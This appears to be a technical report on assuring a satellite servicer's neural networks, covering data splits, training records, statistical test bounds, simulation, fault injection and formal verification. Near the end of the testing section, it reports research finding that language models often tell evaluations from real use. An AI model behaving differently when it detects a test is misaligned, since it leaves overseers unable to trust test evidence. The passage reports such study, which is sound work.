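This check covers only the parameters on the list. If a panel on the client has come loose and nobody listed loose panels, the spreadsheet will still look complete. People who know the client satellite and had no part in the training could help by reviewing the list.

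### Held-out tests

Engineers normally divide their data into three parts. They use the training set to adjust the weights and the validation set to compare settings and designs. The "validation" set has little to do with the validation of safety measures. They hold back the test set to measure the finished network's performance. ECSS gives 80%, 10% and 10% as a common division for fewer than 10,000 items, and 98%, 1% and 1% for more than a million.

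ECSS advises using the test set only once, because choosing between networks by their test scores makes the winner look better than it is. Suppose the company trains 50 networks, each of which gets 2% of images wrong, and tests them all on the same 1,000 images. Each should make about 20 errors, but if their errors are independent, the luckiest will typically make about 11. If the company picks that network and honestly reports its score, it will claim an error rate of 1.1%, little more than half the true rate.

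Information can also leak from the test set into training. If the camera films a laboratory approach at ten images per second, neighbouring images are almost identical. A company that assigns images to the three sets at random will test the network on near-copies of its training images. The company should instead keep all the images from each approach in the same set. ECSS warns that leakage is common even among people who split their data, and that a typical symptom is a suspiciously good score followed by poor performance in service.

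An average failure rate can hide a dangerous weakness. If the estimator fails on 0.1% of ordinary images and 10% of strongly backlit ones, and one image in 20 is backlit, the overall failure rate is about 0.6%. ECSS recommends testing important or difficult subsets separately, which would reveal the 10% failure rate on backlit images. It also suggests tests with unfamiliar inputs, deliberately deceptive images and flipped bits in the weights.

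For networks that sort inputs into classes, ECSS's rule of thumb rates an F1 score above 0.9 as very good. The F1 score combines the proportion of alarms that are correct with the proportion of real cases found. A hazard detector could score above 0.9 and still miss one hazard in ten. ECSS adds that the acceptable level depends on how critical the application is, so a company shouldn't cite the rule as a safety threshold.

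### Training records

ECSS advises developers to record each network they tried, the data they used and the exact version of the training framework, and to justify their final choice. The record should also include the settings that control training, such as how far the weights move at each step.

An investigator may not be able to recreate the network even from a full record. Training involves random choices, and ECSS notes that repeating the same process on the same data can produce a different result. An investigator can usually rebuild conventional software from its source code, but for a network the company has to keep the weights themselves. ECSS recommends keeping the original network and stable intermediate versions as well as the one in service.

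The guidance controller needs a different kind of record because it learned by trial and error in simulation. The company should keep the simulator, the reward formula and the range of starting conditions. If the reward gave many points for a quick arrival and deducted few for excessive speed, a reviewer could see the problem without examining the controller's weights. The handbook concentrates on other kinds of learning and covers reinforcement learning only briefly, so it will help the company more with the estimator than with the controller. The framework by Hobbs and colleagues concentrates on reinforcement learning.

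If the company retrains the estimator after its first mission, the result is a new network, regardless of how that affects the licence. The record should explain why the company retrained it, which data it added, and how the new version performed on all the old tests, because training a network to handle backlit images better can make it worse at something else. ECSS suggests running a new version in parallel with the old one while only the old one controls the system, so the company could compare the two during its second mission.

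### The network that flies

A trained network is often too large or slow for a flight computer. Engineers can remove less important weights (pruning) or store each weight with fewer digits (quantisation). Either step can change the outputs, so a test report on the original network is not direct evidence about the converted one. ECSS therefore recommends repeating the evaluation and tests on the converted network, and then again on the flight hardware.

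The company can show that the tested file and the flight file are the same by comparing their hashes. A hash is a short string of characters that a standard formula computes from the whole file. Changing even one weight will almost certainly change the hash. The licensing body can record the hash in the licence and ask the company to recompute it after loading the software. If the servicer also recomputes the hash in orbit, it can detect weights that radiation has altered in storage.

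The ECSS (2024) web page for the handbook lists MD5 hashes for the document's two versions. An MD5 hash has 32 characters, but the one listed for the PDF has 33, so nobody could match the PDF to it. This error shows why someone should test a configuration record before relying on it. MD5 is also a poor choice for a licence, because people can construct two different files with the same MD5 hash. Newer hash functions such as SHA-256 have no known weakness of this kind.

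The hash should cover the estimator's weights, the program that runs the network and the program that prepares the images, because the output depends on all three. If the image-preparation program scales brightness differently in flight than it did in training, identical weights will give different answers.

The table lists what a reviewer could ask the company for.

| Record | What the reviewer looks for | What should prompt more questions |
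|---|---|---|
| Data provenance | The origin of each image, the source of its label and every processing step | A purchased collection of images with no history |
| Match with the operating domain | Numbers of images for each combination of distance, lighting and view | A domain that the company defined after training, to fit the data it had |
| Held-out tests | The stored division of the data, a log of each use of the test set, and results by condition | Repeated use of the test set, or a single average |
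| Frozen weights | The same hash in the test report, the application and the spacecraft | A test report older than the flight file |
| Tool versions | Exact versions of the training framework, the conversion tool and the program that runs the network | A tool update between testing and launch |
| Retraining | The reason, the change in the data and a full repeat of the tests | New tests only for the condition that prompted the retraining |

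### Learning assurance in aviation

Aviation regulators have been working on the same problem for longer. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) extends conventional software assurance to data collection and network training, an approach it calls learning assurance. ECSS borrowed much from EASA, including many definitions and the method of deriving a network's requirements from its operating domain.

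EASA divides AI applications into three levels: those that assist a human, those that work with one, and those with greater autonomy. Its first guidance covered only the first level, but the servicer would presumably belong to the third because it has no human in the loop. Inxelo Technologies' *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2021) describes a €1.5 million EASA research project to find "concrete means of compliance" with the agency's objectives. An applicant needs both an objective, such as showing that the data are representative, and a means of compliance, which is a particular way of showing it that the authority will accept.

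An industry standard could supply some of those means. EUROCAE, a European body that writes aviation standards, set up a working group on AI in 2019. According to EUROCAE's *New working group*, its first task was to report within six months on where existing standards fall short. The group works jointly with SAE International, EUROCAE's American counterpart, and has more than 500 members by ECSS's count. It next planned to write a process standard for developing and certifying aviation products that use machine learning, which ECSS expected in 2023. But *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026), a paper from a software company, still described the standard as "in development". The paper also cites EASA guidance from 2024 and 2026, so the regulator has kept publishing while the standard is delayed.

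### Connecting the records to a safety claim

A company could produce every record in the table without explaining how those records make the servicer safe. With AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems), a method developed at the University of York, engineers build a safety case as the work proceeds, and a reviewer can challenge any step in its argument. For the estimator, engineers would start from the claim that its error never exceeds 5% of the distance, then derive requirements for the data, such as a minimum number of images for each direction of sunlight. They would then argue that the data meet those requirements, that the training was appropriate, that the tests support the claim, and that the evidence still applies after the network is installed on the spacecraft.

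Petrucci (2025), in *Assuring AI/ML-Enabled Safety-Critical Software in the Space Domain*, reports that AMLAS does not fully align with the European ECSS procedures for verification, validation and review. Petrucci, who works for the satellite manufacturer Thales Alenia Space, proposes an extended version of AMLAS called Aerosafe. It places the work on data, training and deployment within the reviews that ECSS projects already hold, and states a level of confidence for each part of the safety case. For the two highest criticality categories, it adds an independent check of the data and the network. The remaining problems Petrucci lists include rare but critical situations and flight conditions that gradually drift from the training data.

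ESA is also funding work on practical methods for verifying and validating machine learning. The Polish company KP Labs and Airbus Defence and Space are working with the agency on a plan and a software framework, which ESA says they will apply to vision-based navigation, Earth observation and detecting anomalies in satellite telemetry. The navigation case is the closest to the servicer's estimator. The partners hope to extend the ECSS handbook and help establish an industry-wide standard.

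### Why good records don't give a failure rate

The company's third safety claim is that the chance of a collision is below 1 in 1,000 per approach. Development records can't establish that figure, because there is no accepted way to convert the quality of a development process into a probability of failure. Even excellent records would be consistent with a chance of 1 in 100. A reviewer who finds careful data selection and an untouched test set has good reason to be more confident, but can't say how much lower the risk is.

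The test score in the records is typically an average over a collection of images, whereas an aviation safety requirement might limit catastrophic events to one in a billion per flight hour. ECSS quotes a white paper by DEEL, a research consortium of universities and companies, which warns that safety engineers and machine learning specialists often define key concepts of probability differently. Suppose the estimator gets 1 image in 10,000 badly wrong. At 10 centimetres per second, the 100-metre approach takes 1,000 seconds, and at ten images per second the camera takes 10,000 images, so the company should expect about one bad estimate per approach. The consequences depend on whether the errors come singly or in long runs and on how the controller and the backup respond, which the score doesn't measure.

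A defender of process evidence can reply that regulators accept ordinary flight software on the same basis. The general software standard from ECSS (2025) is organised around engineering processes, from defining requirements to maintenance. In Petrucci's account of conventional practice, the criticality of the software determines how deeply independent reviewers examine it. The FAA doesn't require a failure probability for software. On this view, regulators who demand one for a neural network apply a double standard.

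The reply is right that a missing number shouldn't be enough to disqualify a learned component, but the two processes don't contain the same checks. For the most critical conventional software, independent reviewers analyse the design and code in depth and can find an error by reading the line that contains it. Petrucci notes that these reviews do not fully transfer to machine learning, which also needs dataset analysis and robustness tests. Those are useful, but approving every image in the training set doesn't show a reviewer what the network learned from them. Engineers also have decades of experience with how conventionally developed flight software behaves in service, and far less with learned software. It therefore seems reasonable to require good development records from every applicant and to expect more from the tests and protective systems when the software is learned. ECSS similarly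 considers complete verification of a network's possible behaviours typically infeasible, and recommends the safety cage to limit the damage when the network is wrong.

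## Testing and simulation: how many runs support a claim

A test campaign can set an upper limit on the chance of a collision, which development records can't. To do this, the company has to put the servicer through enough approaches, mostly in simulation, and count the collisions. A reviewer can repeat the calculation on a pocket calculator, but it is harder to decide whether the runs should count as evidence.

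### The bound after a clean record

Let *p* be the unknown chance that an approach ends in a collision. Assume for now that it is the same for every approach and that the approaches don't affect one another. One approach avoids a collision with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* approaches all avoid one with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* were large, a long clean record would be very lucky. By convention, statisticians rule out any value of *p* that would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time. The largest value they can't rule out is the 95% upper bound, which solves

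(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

When *p* is small, the left side is almost exactly e^(−*np*). Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, *np* must be about 3, and the bound is about 3/*n*.

The company's third safety claim is a collision risk below 1 in 1,000 per approach. Setting 3/*n* equal to 1/1,000 gives 3,000 clean approaches, and the exact equation gives 2,995. The same number of clean runs would support the 0.999 reliability that the FAA requires of some flight safety systems. The table includes stricter claims and estimates how long the clean runs would take at the earlier figure of 1,000 seconds per approach.

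| Claimed limit per approach | Approaches needed with no collision | Approaches needed with one collision | Clean runs on real-time hardware | Clean runs in a simulator 1,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | about 4,740 | 35 days | 50 minutes |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | about 47,400 | 347 days | 8 hours |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million | about 4.74 million | 95 years | 35 days |

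The column for one collision uses the same reasoning. The chance of at most one collision in *n* approaches is (1 − *p*)^*n* + *np*(1 − *p*)^(*n*−1), which falls to 5% when *np* is about 4.74. One collision in 3,000 approaches therefore raises the bound from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 630, so the claim fails.

After a collision, the company might ask to run another 1,750 approaches. If the licensing body agrees only after seeing the collision, the test becomes easier to pass than it looks. A servicer whose true risk is exactly 1 in 1,000 has a 5% chance of passing the first campaign and about a 7.6% chance of passing one that allows the extension. If the company could run 20 separate campaigns and report the best, the chance would be 64%. The number of runs and the rule for handling failures should therefore be in the test plan before the first run.

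The test can also fail a good system. A servicer with a true risk of 1 in 10,000 per approach, a tenth of the claimed risk, has about a 26% chance of at least one collision in 2,995 approaches. A company that wants to be confident of passing needs a much safer servicer or a longer test plan that tolerates a few failures.

### Why testing alone can't show very high reliability

Civil aviation requires such low failure rates that the same arithmetic gives impractically long test times. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system whose probability of failure during a ten-hour flight must be no more than one in a billion. At that rate, the expected wait for the first failure is 1.14 million years with one copy on test, and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

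Engineers could instead fix each bug as they find it and extrapolate the improvement. Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, tried this with data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aviation target, and finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years.

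Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993) by considering what an observer should expect after a period without failures. If the observer starts with no opinion about the software and sees it run for *t* hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another *s* hours without failing is *t*/(*t* + *s*). After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of another 1,000 is 1 in 2, and the chance of another million is about 1 in 1,000.

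Littlewood and Strigini also asked whether a good development process could fill the gap. If a method has succeeded in ten projects out of ten, and the observer again starts with no opinion, the chance of success in the next project is 11 in 12. That is encouraging but far too weak to support a claim of one in a billion. They concluded that combining the different kinds of evidence helps, but not nearly enough.

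Littlewood and Strigini had argued that there are limits to the reliability anyone can demonstrate, and that these depend on the system and the evidence. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they complained that some people cited them as having set a universal limit of about 1 failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. Others used their argument to defend certifying software without any reliability figure, which they also rejected. If nobody can demonstrate the required level, they wrote, the authority can refuse deployment, accept limited confidence, or openly set a less demanding requirement as a decision about acceptable risk.

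The servicer's third claim, a risk of 1 in 1,000 per 1,000-second approach, is less demanding. It equals about 3.6 in 1,000 per hour, which Butler and Finelli would class as "low reliability". Testing can address a claim at that level, but not the "never" in the first two claims, because no finite number of failure-free runs can reduce the upper bound on risk to zero.

### Giving credit for earlier evidence

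The 3/*n* bound does not account for anything the company knew before the first run. With Bayesian statistics, an assessor can include this knowledge by stating a degree of belief about the failure rate and updating it with the test results. The usual difficulty is that the assessor must assign a probability to every possible failure rate. These probabilities are largely invented, and they can determine the answer when tests produce few or no failures.

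Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, use conservative Bayesian inference to avoid this problem. The assessor states only what the evidence supports, for example 90% confidence that the servicer's collision risk is no worse than 1 in 100,000. Many detailed sets of beliefs fit that statement, and the method finds the one with the least favourable conclusion.

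For a clean test record, the least favourable case is easy to describe. It puts the 90% at exactly 1 in 100,000 and the other 10% just above the claimed limit of 1 in 1,000, where an unsafe servicer is hardest to detect. After *n* clean approaches, the assessor's confidence that the claim is true is at least

0.9(0.99999)^*n* / [0.9(0.99999)^*n* + 0.1(0.999)^*n*].

Confidence starts at 90% and reaches 95% after 755 approaches, about a quarter of the classical number. Starting at 50%, the company would need 2,973 approaches, and starting at 10%, it would need 5,191. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern for self-driving cars. To show with 95% confidence that a car causes no more deaths per mile than human drivers, the classical method requires 275 million miles without a death. Their method requires 69 million with a strong initial belief and 476 million with a weak one.

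A classical 95% confidence level means that an unsafe system would pass the test at most 5% of the time, whereas a Bayesian 95% is the assessor's degree of belief in the claim. A regulator that accepts both should ask which one an applicant is quoting.

Earlier evidence reduces the number of approaches needed, but that reduction disappears quickly if something goes wrong. Suppose the company also accepts that no servicer could have a risk below 1 in 10 million, because hardware can always fail. After one collision, it would need about 9,950 approaches instead of 755. The least favourable assumption is now that a safe servicer would almost never collide, so the collision is strong evidence that this one is unsafe. Salako and Zhao (2022) likewise found in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* that confidence is very sensitive to each additional failure.

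The method also cannot support a claim stricter than the initial one, however long the tests run. In the example, the company could never use it to claim a risk below 1 in 100,000.

The strength of the claim then depends on the evidence for the initial 90% confidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest looking at how often similar systems with similar verification turned out to be as safe as their designers believed, but few learned guidance controllers have long records in orbit. A high initial confidence is easier to justify if it rests on the simple backup, which engineers can check with conventional methods. The licensing body should also check that the company doesn't count evidence twice. If the 90% was based on 10,000 simulated approaches, the company can't reuse 755 of them as the new test.

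### Which runs count

The calculations assume that the test approaches are a random sample of the approaches the servicer will make in orbit. Suppose long shadows fall across the client in one real approach in five, and the servicer hits the client in 1% of those. Its overall risk is then 1 in 500, twice the claimed limit, even if it never fails otherwise. If the simulator produces such shadows in only one approach in 50, the servicer has a 55% chance of completing 2,995 simulated approaches without a collision, which would appear to support the company's false claim. A reviewer should therefore ask whether the tests covered every condition and how the company chose the frequency of each.

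The runs must also be independent. If the company picks 30 starting conditions and varies each one slightly 100 times, it has 3,000 runs, but if the starting condition almost entirely determines the outcome, only about 30 of them are useful trials and the bound is close to 10%. Similarly, 3,000 approaches produce 30 million images, but these can't count as 30 million trials because consecutive images within an approach are nearly identical.

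A reviewer can't assume that correcting for dependence between tests will have a small effect, or one in the expected direction. Salako and Zhao studied cases in which one test may resemble the next, and found that a record with no failures can sometimes inspire less confidence than one with a few, possibly because a perfect record may mean the tests kept repeating the same easy case. They also found that an assessor who starts with too little confidence in the system gains nothing from testing, because good results eventually reduce that confidence further.

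#### Repeating a scenario

With a fully deterministic simulator and frozen networks, repeating a scenario produces the same result and adds no evidence. On the real computer, an image can arrive late in one run and on time in the next, so each scenario has its own chance of failure. If a scenario leads to a collision in 5% of runs, a single run will miss the problem 95% of the time. Testers need 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one collision. To show with 95% confidence that a scenario fails less than 1% of the time, they need 299 runs of it without a failure.

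For an overall risk figure, 3,000 different random approaches are better evidence than 100 repeats of each of 30 approaches, provided the test setup reproduces the timing variations. Repeats are most useful for reproducing failures and for testing the scenarios that matter most, such as the last two metres with a marginal view of the client. As with the image tests, the company should report the results for each scenario separately.

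#### What counts as a failure

A total can also combine different kinds of failure. The backup may abort a safe approach or fail to stop a dangerous one, and only the second is likely to cause a collision. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) found that records that don't distinguish these types of failure can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when an assessor tries to use them cautiously.

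If the backup fires and the servicer backs away safely, testers can't tell from the record whether a collision would have happened otherwise. They can find out by replaying the approach in simulation with the backup switched off. Salako and Muhammad describe this kind of reconstruction for road vehicles and note that the result depends on the model.

#### Changes to the system

If the company retrains the estimator after a simulated collision, the safest approach is to restart the count of simulated runs from zero. Littlewood and Strigini made the same point about bug fixes, which can introduce a worse fault than the one they remove.

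Zhao and colleagues calculated how much of the old record an assessor could keep. In their example, a self-driving car has completed the 69 million clean miles it needed. If the assessor is certain that the new version is at least as safe, the new version needs no more miles. If the assessor is 99% sure, it needs another 19 million. At 80%, it needs 170 million, far more than the original test required, because the assessor's strong initial belief applied only to the old version. The same calculation applies when an unchanged system moves to new surroundings, such as a different client satellite. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) extends this work by giving earlier operation partial weight when conditions change.

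Finally, the bound assumes that a system behaves in the test as it would in use. General-purpose language models may violate that assumption because they can sometimes recognise a test. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best model scored 0.83 at distinguishing records of tests from records of real use, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. People scored 0.92. If an operator used such a model to plan manoeuvres, a clean simulation record would be weaker evidence unless the model had no means of telling the simulator from the spacecraft. The servicer's two small networks do no comparable reasoning, although they may respond to visual quirks that appear only in simulated images.

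### Simulators and real hardware

Fast simulation has largely solved the problem of running enough tests to support moderate claims. As Littlewood and Strigini observed in 2011, the remaining doubt is then about the test equipment and the program that decides whether each run passed. If the simulated thrusters respond faster than the real ones, three million approaches without a failure will yield a very precise reliability estimate for a spacecraft that behaves differently from the real one.

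The company can reduce this doubt by running some of the same approaches on increasingly realistic equipment. In a processor-in-the-loop test, the flight computer runs the networks while a simulator supplies the images and moves the simulated spacecraft. A hardware-in-the-loop test adds real components such as sensors and control electronics. If the results agree, there is more reason to trust the cheaper simulator under the conditions the company compared. A disagreement can be just as useful because it shows what the simulator lacks.

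Developers can usually run only a few realistic tests. Before flying a learned attitude controller, Hobbs and colleagues ran thousands of simple simulations, ten processor tests and eight hardware tests. Even if the eight hardware tests had been independent trials of the final version and none had failed, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate would be 31%. But the ten processor tests revealed an error in the calculation of pointing commands and a need to issue commands less often. Small numbers of realistic tests are good at finding such mistakes, and a regulator should value them for that rather than as evidence of a low failure rate.

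Some interactions are difficult to test on hardware. *Event-Driven Simulation for Rapid Iterative Development of Distributed Space Flight Software* (2025) describes the development of VISORS, a mission that depended on two spacecraft interacting autonomously. The main hardware testbed could model only one of them, so the team couldn't use it to test how they navigated together. Tests of the servicer likewise need at least a convincing stand-in for its client.

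#### Rendered and real images

The simulator is harder to validate for the position estimator, because rendered images have to match what the flight camera would record. A renderer can reproduce the client's shape accurately and still get the glare from its foil, the blur of the lens or the camera's response to deep shadow wrong. A network may have learned to rely on these details, even if people would barely notice the errors.

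The company can photograph a mock-up of the client in a laboratory, render the same scenes, and compare the estimator's errors pair by pair. Suppose the estimator makes no serious errors on 100,000 rendered images or on 300 independent laboratory images. The bound on its serious error rate is then 0.003% for rendered images and 1% for laboratory images. The rendered images don't improve the laboratory bound unless the company shows that the estimator responds to both kinds of image in the same way.

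Laboratories can also test the estimator in motion. Hobbs and colleagues describe robotic arms that carry two mock satellites along paths from a spacecraft simulation, so that a real sensor on one can track the other. The arms never follow their paths perfectly, which adds physical disturbances that a simulator might omit. Scaling magnifies these disturbances, since a centimetre of error in the laboratory can represent metres in space. The setup is therefore a demanding test of robustness, but its error rate does not directly estimate the rate in flight.

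### Searching for rare failures

Random simulation, or Monte Carlo testing, wastes most of its runs on uneventful approaches. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) notes that the method can be inadequate when there are very many possible inputs and failures are rare.

Adaptive stress testing looks for failures directly. A second learning program controls the servicer's surroundings, for example by adding sensor noise, delaying an image or moving a shadow. It earns a reward for causing a collision and loses points for using unlikely disturbances. Over many simulated approaches, it learns which plausible combinations are dangerous. In the notation of *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019), the program tries to

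maximise P(*s*₀, *a*₀, …, *s*ₜ, *a*ₜ), subject to *s*ₜ being in *E*.

Each *s* is a state of the simulation, each *a* is a disturbance, and *E* is the set of states that count as failures. The expression describes the most likely sequence of events that ends in a collision.

The search doesn't require access to the tested software's internals, so it suits black boxes. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee and Mengshoel, 2018) applies it to a prototype aircraft collision avoidance system to look for the most likely near misses in mid-air. The paper also describes a version that finds failures in one system that don't occur in another, which could help the company compare its estimator before and after retraining. *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing* (Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer, 2021) reduces the computation needed by finding failures in a crude simulator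 and then adapting them to a detailed one.

Regulators can't infer a system's failure rate from a single failure path. Suppose the search finds a collision that requires a camera dropout, which happens in 1 approach in 1,000, and an unrelated sensor glitch, which happens in 1 in 100. That combination occurs in about 1 approach in 100,000. But there may be 500 other equally likely combinations that also cause a collision, which would bring the total risk to about 1 in 200.

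A search that finds no failures doesn't give a probability of failure. Each run depends on the results of earlier ones, so the runs are neither independent nor a random sample of real approaches, and the 3/*n* bound doesn't apply. The search may have missed failures because it stopped too early or tried the wrong disturbances. A clean result is reassuring if the same search quickly finds faults that engineers planted, but that reassurance still rests on a judgement about how well the search works.

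#### Weighting the rare cases

Importance sampling estimates a probability. Testers make a rare condition common in the simulation, then weight each run to correct for this. The weight is the condition's real probability divided by its probability in the test.

Suppose a thruster sticks open in 1 approach in 1,000 and causes a collision in a tenth of those cases, for a total risk of 1 in 10,000. Ordinary simulation would need about a million approaches to estimate this risk to within roughly 10%. The testers could instead make the thruster stick in half of 2,000 simulated approaches. They would expect 1,000 stuck thrusters and 100 collisions, and would weight each collision by 0.001/0.5, or 0.002. The estimate is 100 × 0.002 / 2,000, which is again 1 in 10,000, with about the same accuracy from a five-hundredth as many runs.

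This method reduces the number of runs needed only for the danger the testers thought of. Even if the campaign's other 1,000 approaches, which had a working thruster, were all clean, they would only bound the risk in normal approaches at about 3 in 1,000. The company would still need some 3,000 ordinary runs to rule out a larger problem there. The estimate also depends on how often thrusters really stick. If the true figure is 1 in 100, the result is ten times too low. Salako and Muhammad make the related point that such methods typically require detailed prior beliefs, detailed failure data or a validated simulation.

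### Fault injection and radiation tests

Testers can learn what happens when equipment fails by causing the failure themselves. For the servicer, they might hold a thruster open, freeze the camera on one image, delay messages or change bits in the networks' weights. They should do this during simulated approaches in which every command affects the servicer's motion, because a frozen image may be harmless at 80 metres and dangerous at two. The tests should also include faults in the backup. Even a careful programme can postpone fault injection; Hobbs and colleagues had not yet injected sensor or actuator faults into their hardware tests.

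There are too many possible bit flips to test them all, so the company has to sample them. The 1.3 million weights between the hidden layers of the larger network described earlier occupy about 42 million bits if each weight takes 32. Most flips do little. Changing the last bit of a weight, for example, alters it by roughly one part in eight million or less. But one particular flip can turn a weight of 0.5 into a number with 39 digits. If the company flips a randomly chosen bit in each of 2,995 random approaches and sees no collision, it can be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 such flips would cause one.

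That result shows what a flip does, but the company also needs to know how often flips occur. In a radiation test, engineers place the processor in a beam of protons or heavier ions and count the errors. If 40 bits flip in the memory holding the weights after 10 billion particles pass through each square centimetre, and the orbit delivers 100,000 comparable particles per square centimetre each day, the company should expect 0.0004 flips a day. These figures are invented, and a real calculation must allow for particles of different types and energies. Engineers should also watch for crashes and damaging surges of current, and run the flight network during the test, because errors in the arithmetic units may never appear in stored memory.

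The time since the company last checked the weights can matter more than the length of the approach. At 0.0004 flips a day, the chance of a new flip during a 1,000-second approach is about 5 in a million. If the weights have been in memory for 60 days without a check, the chance that at least one bit has flipped is about 2.4%. Running the hash check just before the approach, and reloading the weights if it fails, would remove most of that risk.

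## Mathematical proof about neural networks

A mathematical proof can establish the "never" in the company's first two safety claims, which testing can't, because a proof covers every input in a stated set, including those nobody thought to test. Engineers specify a condition on the network's inputs and a condition on its outputs. A program called a verifier then tries to prove that the output condition holds whenever the input condition does.

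*Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (Mandal, Amir et al., 2024) explains that many verifiers check a property by searching for an exception, which is an input that meets the property's conditions but produces a forbidden output. If the verifier finds one, anybody can confirm it by running the network once. If it shows that no exception exists, the property holds for every input that meets the conditions. The result is "unknown" if the verifier runs out of time or calculates too coarsely to decide.

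### A network small enough to check by hand

Suppose a toy controller has one input, *x*, which is how far the servicer's closing speed falls short of its target. It lies between −2 and 2 centimetres per second. The network has two nodes of the common type called ReLU (rectified linear unit), which output zero unless their input is positive:

- *a* = max(0, *x* + 1)
- *b* = max(0, *x* − 1)

The forward thrust is *y* = *a* − *b*, and the engineers want to prove that it never exceeds 2.5 units.

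The quickest method is to calculate interval bounds. Since *x* + 1 lies between −1 and 3, *a* lies between 0 and 3. Likewise, *b* lies between 0 and 1. The thrust therefore can't exceed 3 − 0 = 3, but this bound is too high to prove the claim because the method treats the two nodes as independent. A thrust of 3 would need *a* = 3, which requires *x* to be 2, and *b* = 0, which requires *x* to be 1 or less.

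The engineers can tighten the bound by splitting the problem according to whether the second node is on.

| Range of *x* | Second node | Formula for the thrust | Thrust |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 to 1 | Off | *a* | 0 to 2 |
| 1 to 2 | On | (*x* + 1) − (*x* − 1) | Exactly 2 |

The two cases cover every possible *x*, and the thrust never exceeds 2 in either. This proves the claim for infinitely many inputs.

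Splitting can double the number of cases with each extra node. With 300 nodes, the number of on-off combinations has 91 digits. A good verifier skips most of them, but the problem is NP-complete, and the running time of every known method grows exponentially in the worst case.

Modern verifiers reduce the splitting by using sloping lines as bounds instead of fixed numbers. In the toy network, *a* is never above 0.75*x* + 1.5, and *b* is never below 0.75*x* − 0.75. Subtracting the second line from the first cancels *x* and leaves an upper bound of 2.25 on the thrust, which proves the claim without any splitting. The verifier can choose the slope of the lower line, within limits. A flat line at zero would have given a bound of 3 again, so a verifier's success depends largely on finding good slopes.

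### From Reluplex to the 2026 competition

Reluplex, a verifier published in 2017, made proofs practical for networks of a few hundred nodes by splitting a node into cases only when necessary. Its best-known test was on networks for ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes 45 such networks, each with 300 nodes in six layers. Each network takes five numbers that describe the aircraft's situation and scores five possible turn advisories. A property to prove might be that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close ahead. The original proof attempts took from seconds to days, and some never finished.

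The same problems are now routine. In the 2026 competition, three verifiers each solved all 186 ACAS Xu tasks, with a limit of 116 seconds per task. They proved 139 properties and found counterexamples to the other 47. The number of teams grew from eight in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*) to eleven in 2026. The winning verifier, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks on the main track.

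That success rate doesn't transfer directly to a new spacecraft, because the competition's tasks have to be ones that verifiers might solve within its time limits. The winner failed on 22 of the 60 tasks in one set drawn deliberately from difficult image networks. The servicer's guidance controller is more like the ACAS Xu networks, because its inputs are a few measurements rather than an image. If it is about as small, a regulator can realistically ask for a proof about its individual commands. Verifiers would be much less certain to succeed on a controller with six layers of 512 nodes.

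### Following the spacecraft over time

Outputs that are acceptable individually can still together cause an accident. *A Hybrid Partitioning Strategy for Backward Reachability of Neural Feedback Loops* (2022) cites a 2022 paper titled *Closed-loop ACAS Xu NNCS is unsafe*. "NNCS" stands for neural network control system, and "closed-loop" means that the analysis includes how each output affects the next input.

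A related competition, ARCH-COMP, tests verifiers on closed-loop problems. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes one problem in which nine small networks tell a pilot to climb or descend as another aircraft approaches. Two verifiers checked eight combinations of initial vertical speed and pilot response. They proved that the aircraft avoid a near miss in three of them and found a near miss in the other five.

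The usual method for such problems is reachability analysis. The verifier starts with the set of all allowed initial states, such as every permitted position and velocity. For each control step, it calculates the commands the network could give and the states those commands could lead to. If none of the resulting sets contains a forbidden state, no trajectory can reach one.

The exact sets of reachable states are usually too complicated to store, so the verifier replaces each with a simpler shape that contains it. This over-approximation keeps the proof valid but adds states the spacecraft could never reach, and the excess carries over into the next step.

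Suppose the servicer is up to 1 metre to either side of its approach line, and the controller removes half of the offset every second. After ten seconds, the true offset is at most a millimetre. A crude verifier that treats the offset and the correction as independent must allow for a correction of up to half a metre in the wrong direction in the first second. Its bound on the offset grows by half each second and reaches 58 metres after ten, so it cannot prove that the controller brings the servicer back to the line.

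Better verifiers use shapes that preserve much of the link between the state and the command. They can also divide the initial set into small pieces and analyse each separately, which takes more computing time. CROWN-Reach needed 1,024 pieces and 58 minutes to solve an ARCH problem about a small four-rotor aircraft.

#### Docking and attitude control

Two of the ARCH problems involve spacecraft. The table also includes the four-rotor aircraft because describing its motion takes more numbers (called "states") than describing the motion of either spacecraft.

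| Problem | States | Network | Time covered | Result in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spacecraft docking in two dimensions | 4 | 2 layers of 256 nodes | 40 seconds | Unsolved |
| Attitude control (turning a rigid body) | 6 | 3 layers of 64 nodes | 3 seconds | CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach proved it |
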